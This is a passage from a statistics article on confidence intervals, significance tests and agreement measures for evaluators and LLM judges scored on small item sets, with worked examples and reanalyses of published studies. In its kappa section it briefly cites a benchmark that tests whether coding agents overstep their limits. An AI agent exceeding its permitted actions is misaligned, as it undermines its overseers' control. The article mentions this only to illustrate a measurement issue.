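The zero-width problem also affects intervals for the difference between two evaluators on the same items. If A and B agree on all 40 items, every item-by-item difference is 0, and the textbook paired interval runs from 0 to 0. Yet two evaluators with a real gap of a few points could easily agree on all 40.

Bonett and Price proposed a simple repair. Add one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then apply the textbook formula. If A alone is right on *a* items and B alone on *b*, let *p*<sub>A</sub> = (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *p*<sub>B</sub> = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The interval is

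$$(p_A - p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A + p_B - (p_A - p_B)^2}{n+2}}$$

In the running example, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 9/42 = 0.214 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 5/42 = 0.119. The difference is 0.095 and the standard error is 0.088, so the interval runs from −8 to +27 points. The textbook paired interval was −7 to +27, so adding the two imaginary items changes the interval little when there are 12 discordant items. It changes the interval considerably when there are few. For example, two evaluators that agree on every item get an interval of −7 to +7 points.

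In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval kept at least 92% coverage in every setting, the highest minimum of the 14 methods tested. A modified May–Johnson interval was narrower, but its coverage fell to 80% in its worst setting.

### Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead of a formula. In the simplest version, they draw 40 items at random from their own 40, allowing repeats, recompute the gap, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed gaps is the interval. The bootstrap doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, so it has a reputation for being safe.

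The percentile bootstrap interval is unreliable on small sets because the resampled sets can contain only items from the original set. Suppose that, on 40 items, A alone is right on four, B alone on none, and they agree on the other 36. No resampled set can contain an item that B wins, so a resampled set has a gap of zero only if it leaves out all four of A's wins. This happens with probability 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or 1.5%. The 95% interval cuts off the bottom 2.5%, so it excludes zero, running from 2.5 to 20 points, and A looks significantly better. An exact test on the same four discordant items gives p = 0.125, and the Bonett–Price interval, −2 to +21 points, includes zero.

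The table shows the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value in Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong scores.

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, textbook | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| One evaluator, bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| One evaluator, Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Gap, bootstrap | 63% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
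| Gap, Bonett–Price | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

A refined bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew did worse than the simple one for gaps, with 55% coverage at 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues also found the bootstrap overconfident on small sets in every experiment where they tried it. Coverage is closer to 95% with graded scores. At 15 items, the simple bootstrap covered the average of marks from 1 to 5 in 92% of cases. A "smooth" bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score, reaches 95% on graded scores, but its intervals become wider than necessary as the set grows. Arawjo advises against all bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100 items.

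The Bonett–Price interval, by contrast, is too wide. Its coverage at 15 items is 99%, so a researcher who uses it will miss some real differences.

### Items from the same document

The Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals both assume independent items. When items come in groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the covariances between items of the same group to the usual variance. In an extreme case, the 40 items come from 8 documents with five each, and A gets every item right on six documents and every item wrong on two. The ordinary standard error of its 75% accuracy is 6.8 points. The clustered one is 15.3 points, the same as for 8 independent items, because each document effectively counts as one item.

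Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped items by giving each group its own success rate, which varied around the evaluator's overall accuracy. On small sets, intervals from the clustered standard error still contained the true accuracy too rarely. Two likely reasons are that the formula estimates the variation between groups from only a few groups, and that a perfect score still gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, which ignores the grouping, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

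Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size, but the researchers had drawn the simulated data from that same model. Even when they later fixed the overall accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, they still drew the strength of the grouping from the model's prior, which implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between items in a group. That is plausible for questions about one passage, since Miller's figures for DROP imply a correlation of roughly 0.5. The simulation is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on items that are only loosely related.

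### The Bayesian paired method and its critic

For comparing two evaluators, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method instead of a formula. In the running example, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 guesses. Each consists of an accuracy for A and one for B, both anywhere from 0 to 100% with equal probability, and a correlation between them that is usually positive.
2. For each guess, calculate the probability of the observed table, with 22 items that both evaluators get right, 8 that only A does, 4 that only B does and 6 that neither does.
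3. Resample the guesses in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the middle 95% of the gaps in the resampled guesses.

The result is easier to interpret than a confidence interval because the researcher can also count how often A beats B among the resampled guesses. A simpler version that ignores the pairing gives about an 83% probability that A is better. This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.39, since the two numbers measure different things. The 83% depends on treating every pair of accuracies as equally likely at the start. A researcher who expected the two evaluators' accuracies to be within a few points of each other would get a probability closer to 50%.

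In the main simulation, the paired Bayesian interval had close to the right coverage at all four sizes, while the textbook and bootstrap intervals fell well short on small sets. The Bayesian result was guaranteed because the simulation draws the true accuracies from the distribution that the method assumes. Under that condition, its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average at any sample size. The assumed distribution also describes real comparisons poorly. It puts the two accuracies 33 points apart on average and within 10 points of each other only 19% of the time, but people usually run a significance test because two evaluators are close.

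In their more informative experiments, Bowyer and colleagues used true accuracies that did not follow the prior. They drew the accuracies from narrower distributions, or fixed them at particular values with gaps of 0, 3 or 8 points. The Bayesian interval generally did at least as well as the textbook paired interval, and better when there was a real gap. These comparisons did not include Bonett–Price.

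Arawjo compared the two directly, on settings that neither method had assumed, and preferred Bonett–Price:

| | Bonett–Price | Bayesian paired |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Coverage in the worst setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Time per interval (milliseconds) | 0.07 | 5.3 |

The case against the Bayesian method is weaker than it looks. Each setting had only 300 simulated sets, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between the two worst cases could be due to chance. Both false-positive rates are well below 5%, and the Bayesian method detects more of the real differences. A few thousandths of a second of running time don't matter for one set of 40 items.

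Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because, as the data narrow the range of plausible accuracies, fewer of the 10,000 random guesses land near it. That would be a limit of the computation rather than of the Bayesian approach, and it doesn't affect a set of 40. Either method is defensible at that size, but anyone can check Bonett–Price with a calculator.

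### McNemar's test and the mid-p correction

The test that gave p = 0.39 for the running example's 8–4 split is the exact form of McNemar's test. In Arawjo's simulations, its false-positive rate was only 0.3% at 20 items and 1.1% at 50.

The mid-p version makes the test less strict by counting only half the probability of the observed split in the p-value. Twelve fair coin tosses split 8–4 in a given direction with probability 495/4096 = 0.121. Subtracting half of that from each direction lowers the p-value from 0.388 to 0.267.

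The change sometimes affects which results are significant. If all the discordant items favour A, five are now enough for significance instead of six, with a mid-p value of 0.031. A 7–1 split also becomes significant, at 0.039 instead of 0.070. With 12 discordant items, A still needs a 10–2 split, because 9–3 has a mid-p value of 0.092.

Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test does not guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In the simulations, its false-positive rate averaged 1.9% and reached 7.7% in the worst setting. Its power was 33%, compared with 28% for the exact test. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test. For a decision that would be hard to reverse, the exact test is the more cautious choice, and its power is only a few points lower.

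### Tests for graded scores

Some evaluators give marks rather than verdicts. If the gold labels are also marks, a natural score for each item is the distance between the evaluator's mark and the human one. Suppose A and B mark seven items out of 100. A is closer to the human mark on six of them, by 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, and B is closer on the seventh by 1 point. McNemar's test would use only the 6–1 split, which gives p = 0.125, and would not account for how small B's one win is.

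The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences' sizes. The seven differences are ranked by size, smallest first, and B's win has rank 1. If the evaluators were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so all 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 patterns of signs would be equally likely. B's ranks sum to 1 or less in only two of them. Doubling for the opposite direction gives p = 4/128 = 0.031.

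A permutation test uses the same 128 patterns but compares the average difference instead of the ranks, and here it also gives 0.031. The two tests give different results when one difference is very large. If B were closer by 20 points on the seventh item instead of 1, that difference would have the highest rank, 7, and Wilcoxon's p-value would be 0.30. The permutation test would give 0.83, because the 20-point loss nearly cancels A's six small wins.

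Which result is more useful depends on how much large mistakes matter. If one mark that is 20 points off does as much harm as several small errors, the average is the right summary, and a permutation test suits it. Wilcoxon is safer if the marks only give an order, so that the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, or if a single odd item could dominate the average. For right-or-wrong scores, all non-zero differences have the same size, and the permutation test becomes the exact McNemar test.

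In Arawjo's simulations with scores between 0 and 1, the permutation and Wilcoxon tests both had a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a power of about 54%, and an ordinary paired t-test did equally well. With marks from 1 to 5, where many differences are tied, the permutation test was more cautious, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a power of 43%, compared with 4.1% and 47% for Wilcoxon. Arawjo chose Wilcoxon partly because it is familiar in many fields. The simulations give no strong reason to abandon a t-test that is already planned.

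The table lists Arawjo's recommendations for sets of 15 to 100 items.

| Type of score | Interval for one evaluator | Interval for a gap | p-value for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar, mid-p |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon |
| Marks from 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Normal-inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon |

The logit-t interval converts the average to an unbounded scale, computes a t-interval there and converts the ends back, which keeps them within the original range. The normal-inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian and starts from weak assumptions about the average and the spread. Like Wilson's interval, both replace the textbook interval because it is too narrow when scores pile up at one end of a scale.

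### Eight prompts and 20 items

All of these methods compare two evaluators at a time, but a developer often has more. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small language model that sorts customer-support tickets into categories. They ranged from a bare instruction to prompts with worked examples, a persona or step-by-step reasoning. The model ran each prompt on 120 tickets with known categories. Arawjo then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 tickets to see what someone with only those 20 would have concluded.

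A developer who picked the highest bar on a chart would have missed the best prompt 43% of the time. The best prompt is the one that scored highest on all 120 tickets, which are themselves a sample. The 43% includes near-ties as well as bad choices, and it doesn't show how much accuracy the wrong choices lost. Still, it is consistent with Yauney and colleagues' results on a much larger benchmark, where no way of choosing ten questions correctly ranked models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time.

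Looking for error bars of one standard error that don't overlap would have led to the opposite problem, since the bars separated in only 0.1% of the draws. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and simple bootstrap intervals for those pairs contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%. Even after a correction for the number of comparisons, at least one of the 28 intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of the draws.

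Bonett–Price intervals with the same correction had at least one miss in only 0.6% of the draws, far below the 5% that the correction allows. They were so cautious that they ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. With 80 tickets, they ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, along with about two of the other seven, and in 1,500 draws they never rejected the best one. Twenty tickets were too few to tell these eight prompts apart, and the bootstrap's narrower intervals only made the data look more informative than they were.

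### Correcting for many comparisons

With 28 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, at least one would come out significant 76% of the time. Comparing eight prompts in pairs also takes 28 tests, but these share items and prompts, so the probability would be lower. A developer who tests every pair will still often get a false positive when there are no real differences. Corrections aim to keep the probability of any false positive across all the tests at 5%.

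The Šidák correction tests each of *m* comparisons at the level 1 − 0.95<sup>1/*m*</sup>. For three comparisons this is 1.7%, and for 28 it is 0.18%. Confidence intervals can also be built at these levels, which widens them so that all hold at once with 95% probability. If A and B were two of eight evaluators, the interval for A's lead would widen from [−8, +27] points to [−18, +37].

Holm's method corrects p-values in steps. Suppose the three comparisons among evaluators A, B and C have p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2. The smallest is below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so that comparison is significant. The next is above its threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the procedure stops with one significant result.

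Shaffer's refinement relaxes the later steps. If A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. The second p-value therefore only has to be below 0.05, which makes 0.03 significant.

The Romano–Wolf method accounts for how strongly the comparisons are related by resampling the items many times in a way that removes any real differences. It records the largest test statistic among all the comparisons in each resample and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. It then drops the comparisons that exceed the threshold and repeats the process with the rest. Test statistics for related comparisons tend to be large or small together, so their maximum is lower than for independent ones, and the threshold is less strict.

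Romano–Wolf depends on resampling, so it shares some of the bootstrap's weaknesses. On samples of 10 from real benchmarks, its false positive rate was 7.8%. Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's method for fewer, or whenever any evaluator has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. Using any of these methods correctly matters more than which one is chosen. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, the simplest correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons, identified the best evaluator as significantly better than all the others 21.0% of the time. Holm's method did so 21.9% of the time, and Shaffer's and Romano–Wolf both did so 22.8% of the time.

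The number of comparisons costs far more. The table applies the Šidák levels to an exact test on 40 items, 12 of them discordant.

| Evaluators | Pairs to compare | Level for each pair | Narrowest significant split | Lead on 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 10–2 | 20 points |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7% | 11–1 | 25 points |
| 5 | 10 | 0.51% | 12–0 | 30 points |
| 8 | 28 | 0.18% | 12–0 | 30 points |
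| 20 | 190 | 0.027% | none | none |

On the 20 tickets of Arawjo's experiment, an exact test at the significance level corrected for 28 pairs needs at least 11 discordant items, all favouring the same prompt, which is a lead of 55 percentage points. A developer can reduce the lead required by choosing which comparisons to test before seeing the scores. If seven new prompts are candidates to replace one already in use, only 7 comparisons are needed, and an 11–1 split of 12 discordant items is enough. Choosing the comparisons afterwards because they look promising brings back the multiple-comparisons problem.

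### Mixed models

Another way to compare many evaluators is to analyse all their scores together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose generalized linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version gives each evaluator *j* an ability and each item *i* an easiness, and adds them to get the log-odds of a correct answer:

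$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j + b_i$$

The model treats the easiness values *b*<sub>i</sub> as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread. It can then estimate an evaluator's generalized accuracy, assuming that new items come from the same distribution.

The researchers applied such models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The plain average already gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, so the models improve only precision, and that improvement depends on additional assumptions.

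The statistical model also separates variation between items from variation between runs. The language models scored about 83% on average on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. A language model tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while its answers to the same logic problem varied more from run to run. The estimated difficulties can also reveal faults in a benchmark. On a set of hard science questions, they were only weakly related to the difficulties the question writers had assigned.

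These benefits come from having many models answer many questions. Arawjo notes that Keller and colleagues cover only right-or-wrong scores and warn that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method. In the running example, two evaluators on 40 items produce four counts (22, 8, 4 and 6). The counts must add up to 40, so only three are free to vary. The model also estimates three quantities: A's ability, B's ability and the spread of the easiness values. It can therefore fit the table almost perfectly even if its assumptions are false, leaving no data to check them.

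Running more evaluators on the same items would provide that check. If a team has ten other judges available, scoring the 40 items with all of them takes little effort and shows which items are hard and whether the model fits. But it adds no items, so a narrower interval for A's accuracy on new cases would depend on the assumption that item easiness is normally distributed, which 40 items are too few to test closely.

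## Reanalyses of metrics scored by agreement or correlation

Accuracy suits evaluators that give verdicts. When an evaluator gives numerical scores, researchers usually report how closely its scores follow human ones, because an evaluator that scores everything two points too low can still rank outputs correctly. They use correlation coefficients when the evaluator and the humans both give scores, Cohen's kappa when both sort items into categories, and the area under the ROC curve when the evaluator gives scores and the human labels are yes-or-no. Papers that introduce evaluators have often reported these results without any measure of uncertainty. Several teams have since reanalyzed the underlying scores to see which reported improvements could be due to chance.

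### Correlation on 30 items

Pearson's correlation measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. If *x* is the human mark for an item, *y* the evaluator's mark, and *x̄* and *ȳ* their averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y-\bar y)^2}}$$

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the marks.

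The standard interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) whatever the true correlation. For a correlation of 0.6 on 30 items, *z* is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.192, so the interval for *z* runs from 0.316 to 1.070. This converts back to correlations of 0.31 to 0.79, so an evaluator with this result might follow human judgment loosely or closely. With 100 items, the interval is still 0.46 to 0.71. Spearman's correlation has a slightly larger standard error, and its interval for 30 items would be 0.28 to 0.80.

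Fisher's interval assumes that both sets of marks are normally distributed, and a single outlier can make it unreliable. Suppose a judge's marks are uncorrelated with the human marks on 29 items, but the judge and the humans both give the thirtieth a mark four standard deviations below the mean of the rest. Pearson's correlation over all 30 items is then 0.35. Spearman's is only about 0.10, because it uses ranks, which show that the item came last but not by how much.

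Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, compared two machine translation metrics, AMBER and TerrorCat, on a set of Spanish-to-English systems. Both had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with human judgment, but AMBER's Pearson correlation was 0.881 and TerrorCat's was 0.971. Most of that gap came from the system that people rated lowest.

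Correlation can't be computed if an evaluator gives every item the same mark. This happened in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, where an LLM judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on some grading criteria.

A p-value for a correlation is evidence only against a correlation of zero, though researchers sometimes offer it as proof that a judge is reliable. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an LLM judge's factuality scores had a correlation of 0.884 with human ratings on 100 outputs, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−34</sup>. On 100 items, a correlation of 0.2 would also be significant, but it would be too weak to make a judge reliable. The Fisher interval, about 0.83 to 0.92, is better evidence for the judge.

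### Kappa and AUC when one label is rare

Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement, *P*<sub>o</sub>, for the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose the 40 gold labels in the running example split evenly, and evaluator A, which is right on 30, makes five mistakes of each kind. *P*<sub>o</sub> is 0.75. A and the human each call half the items acceptable, so they would agree half the time by chance (*P*<sub>e</sub> = 0.5), and kappa is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The approximate standard error is √(*P*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>o</sub>)/*n*)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>) = 0.137. The 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.77, which is fair to substantial agreement on the usual verbal scale.

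Kappa is much less stable when one label is rare. Suppose only five of the 40 outputs are unacceptable, and a judge wrongly flags two of the 35 acceptable ones. The table shows the judge's kappa for each number of unacceptable outputs it might catch. The last column gives the probability of each result if the judge catches 60% of unacceptable outputs in the long run.

| Unacceptable outputs caught, of 5 | Accuracy | Kappa | Probability |
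|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | −0.08 | 1% |
| 1 | 85% | 0.17 | 8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.38 | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.54 | 35% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 0.68 | 26% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.80 | 8% |

One item moves kappa by about 0.15, compared with 0.05 on the balanced set. If the judge catches three, the approximate formula gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.97. A fuller formula, which also treats chance agreement as an estimate, gives 0.15 to 0.94.

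Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. A judge that is right on 75% of acceptable outputs and 75% of unacceptable ones has a kappa of 0.50 when half the outputs are unacceptable, but only 0.30 when one in eight is. Kappas from two sets with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, one judge's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.85 for one kind of violation to −0.02 for another. The researchers attribute the low values mainly to the rarity of violations, since raw agreement stayed high. But when violations are rare, a judge that never flags anything also has high raw agreement. In the example with five unacceptable outputs, such a judge would agree with the human on 87.5% of items but have a kappa of 0, which is appropriate because it finds no violations.

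Some researchers report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, 2*P*<sub>o</sub> − 1, alongside the ordinary one. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) used it to check how well language models selected studies for a literature review. On 53 records that split 38 to 15, the two were close, at 0.81 and 0.78. With only five unacceptable outputs, the judge that never flags anything would have an adjusted kappa of 0.75 but an ordinary kappa of 0.

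The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not require a pass mark. The curve plots the share of unacceptable outputs that the evaluator catches against the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags, at every possible pass mark. On a labelled set, the area is the share of pairs of one unacceptable and one acceptable output that the evaluator ranks correctly. Five unacceptable outputs and 35 acceptable ones make 175 pairs, but each unacceptable output appears in a fifth of them. If the evaluator moved one of the five from the bottom of its ranking to the top, the AUC would fall by 0.2.

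Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives an approximate standard error of 0.071 for an AUC of 0.8 on 40 balanced items, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.94. If only five of the 40 outputs are unacceptable, the standard error rises to 0.124 and the interval runs from 0.56 to beyond 1. For both kappa and AUC, the number of items in the rarer class matters more than the total.

### Two evaluators and the same human scores

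To show that a new metric is better than an old one, researchers usually compare the two metrics' correlations with the same human scores. Those correlations are dependent, because an item with an odd human score lowers both and similar metrics tend to make errors on the same items. As with accuracy, a paired comparison can use this dependence.

Graham and Baldwin introduced a test to machine translation that does so, which E. J. Williams had published in 1959. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the evaluators' correlations with the human scores and *r*<sub>AB</sub> their correlation with each other. The statistic is

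$$t = (r_A - r_B)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_A+r_B)^2}{4}(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

where *K* = 1 − *r*<sub>A</sub>² − *r*<sub>B</sub>² − *r*<sub>AB</sub>² + 2*r*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>*r*<sub>AB</sub>, and a t-distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom gives the p-value.

Suppose that on 40 items, metric A has a correlation of 0.6 with the human marks and metric B has 0.4. A test that assumes the two correlations come from separate sets of items gives p = 0.25. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the Williams test gives t = 1.51 and p = 0.14. If their correlation is 0.9, it gives t = 3.71 and p = 0.0007, because chance is less likely to produce a gap of 0.2 between the human correlations of two metrics that nearly always agree.

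Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics entered in a 2012 competition, on seven language pairs. Only 34% of the metrics significantly outperformed BLEU, the standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and none did so for every language pair. For Spanish to English, TerrorCat had the highest correlation but was not significantly better than the next four metrics. The share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% for Czech to English to 82% for English to French. Graham and Baldwin ran a one-sided test in both directions, which would make about 10% of equally good pairs look different, so the 3% is not evidence of any difference.

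The translation competition later adopted the Williams test and named as winners all the metrics that no other metric significantly outperformed. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) notes that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese to English in 2017 under this rule. The rule produces more winners when the test has less power, so a long list of winners may only mean there was too little data.

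The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores. A paired permutation test does not. It goes like this for two evaluators that mark the same 40 items:

1. Put A's and B's marks on a common scale, and record the gap between their correlations with the human marks.
2. For each item, toss a coin and swap A's and B's marks if it comes up heads.
3. Recompute both correlations and the gap between them.
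4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the original one.

Every shuffle leaves the human marks unchanged and keeps each evaluator's mark with its item, so it preserves the dependence. The test assumes that equally good evaluators have interchangeable rescaled marks.

### Resampling systems, inputs or both

Metrics for translation and summarisation are used to rank systems, so researchers often compute correlation at the system level. They average each system's scores over all its outputs, for the metric and for the human judges, and correlate the averages. The number of data points is then the number of systems, however many outputs people have rated. In *FindLink* (2026), an LLM judge's averages for 12 systems on 24 questions correlated at 0.958 with the human averages (Fisher interval 0.85 to 0.99). The paper warns that this does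 not make the judge interchangeable with people on single items. The judge gave one system an average of 2.25 out of 5, while the human reviewers gave it 3.48.

With few systems, even a high correlation is a very uncertain estimate. A correlation of 0.9 over four systems has a 95% Fisher interval from −0.45 to nearly 1.

A correlation computed over several systems and inputs depends on which systems and inputs were chosen. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared three ways of bootstrapping such data. Resampling only the inputs supports claims about the same systems on new inputs, while resampling only the systems supports claims about new systems on the same inputs. Resampling both is appropriate for people who want to use the metric on new systems and new inputs, as most do.

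They checked the intervals on three sets of human-rated summaries. In each of 1,000 trials, they split the systems and the inputs into halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and recorded whether it contained the correlation measured on the other half. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation at the system level.

| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
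|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs works best. But the second half is itself a sample, so if the halves were equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are somewhat too wide on two of the three sets, and resampling systems alone gives intervals that are only slightly too narrow. Resampling inputs alone gives intervals that are clearly too narrow on all three, because it ignores the larger source of variation, the choice of systems.

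The intervals from resampling both were very wide. Deutsch and colleagues gave an example using ROUGE, the standard word-overlap metric for summaries, and Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. For one version of ROUGE, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on the set with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on the set with 16. The second interval means that the metric might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

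Deutsch and colleagues then compared nine other metrics with ROUGE, using a permutation test that swaps the two metrics' scores for individual summaries. Only BERTScore and QAEval, the second of which they had helped develop, improved on ROUGE in several settings. None of the others consistently beat every version of ROUGE. On the third dataset, where summaries had been chosen to cover a range of metric scores rather than at random, the ROUGE versions did well and the results were less clear.

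To measure power, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE with a version of ROUGE computed on only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference most often, and the Williams test almost never did. The Williams test has more power when correlations are high. On 231 pairs of translation metrics with an average correlation of 0.9, it found 81 significant differences, but only 3 after Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6.

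They did not measure the permutation test's false-positive rate, which may be too high at the system level. After the two metrics' scores are randomly swapped over 100 summaries, each shuffled metric is close to an even blend of the two, so the shuffled gaps are small. These gaps reflect chance variation in the summaries but hardly any in the choice of systems. A metric that happened to suit those 16 systems could therefore come out significantly better. The problem doesn't arise for a correlation over 40 separate items.

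Some researchers choose a correlation measure by how well it separates metrics. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) ran permutation tests with many measures and found that system-level correlations separated metrics least, while Pearson's correlation separated them better than Spearman's or Kendall's. A measure that separates metrics more often may not do so correctly.

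### Reanalyses of LLM judges

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used the permutation test of Deutsch and colleagues in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* to rank 48 evaluators, 12 of them general-purpose language models with a simple grading prompt. GPT-4.1 had the best system-level score, 0.849, on a measure of how often an evaluator and the human raters agree about which system is better. On individual passages it scored 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a character-overlap metric from 2015. A judge can be unreliable on single passages and still rank systems well because its errors partly cancel over hundreds of passages, but they have much less chance to cancel over a few dozen labelled items.

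The reanalysis also shows how much the number of "significant" differences depends on the measure. At the system level, Lavie and colleagues tried two versions of pairwise agreement. They gave almost identical scores and rankings, but one divided the evaluators into 20 groups of statistically similar performance and the other into 10.

Conclusions from smaller sets are more fragile. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured how far graders agreed on 15 Thai bar-exam answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for several raters. Alpha was 0.39 higher among the LLM judges than among the human examiners, with a bootstrap interval of 0.03 to 0.76. Simulations show that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow at this size, so a lower end of 0.03 is weak evidence of any difference. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the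 LLM judges are more accurate, since they can share the same mistakes.

*CLIN* (2026) describes a system for scoring creativity in short Persian texts and uses a paired bootstrap to compare its Spearman correlations with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system was significantly better at judging elaboration. The interval for the gap in correlation was 0.05 to 0.44, and the p-value of 0.011 remains significant after correction for the three qualities tested. The gaps for originality and fluency were not significant, and the paper concludes that the two perform comparably on these qualities. That conclusion would also require intervals narrow enough to exclude differences that matter.

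Neither kappa nor a correlation has a natural cut-off for trusting an LLM judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose using human disagreement as the benchmark. Their test leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the one left out does. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. They found that at least one of six language models passed on nine of ten existing datasets.

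The test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. Its version resamples items, draws at least three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the labels falls. By default, a judge passes if the evidence rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best of several prompts for each combination, they passed in 95, though some of the increase is probably luck, because the prompts were chosen and tested on the same data. Judges that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100. Passing does not make it safe to run significance tests directly on a judge's scores, as Arawjo shows.

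Resampling can also extend to the judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine LLM judges score 42 systems and found that some judges consistently favour certain systems. Only adding judges reduces this part of the error; adding items does not. On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 published improvements that Anand collected was 0.28 points. These thresholds apply to claims about what LLM judges in general would prefer and are too strict for a claim about one named judge. They also depend on which judges are in the panel, which here included a deliberately weak one.

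### What published numbers leave out

Without item-level scores, a reanalysis can do little more than add intervals to the published numbers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies this way. Kappa between judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies it compared, and correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 in thirteen.

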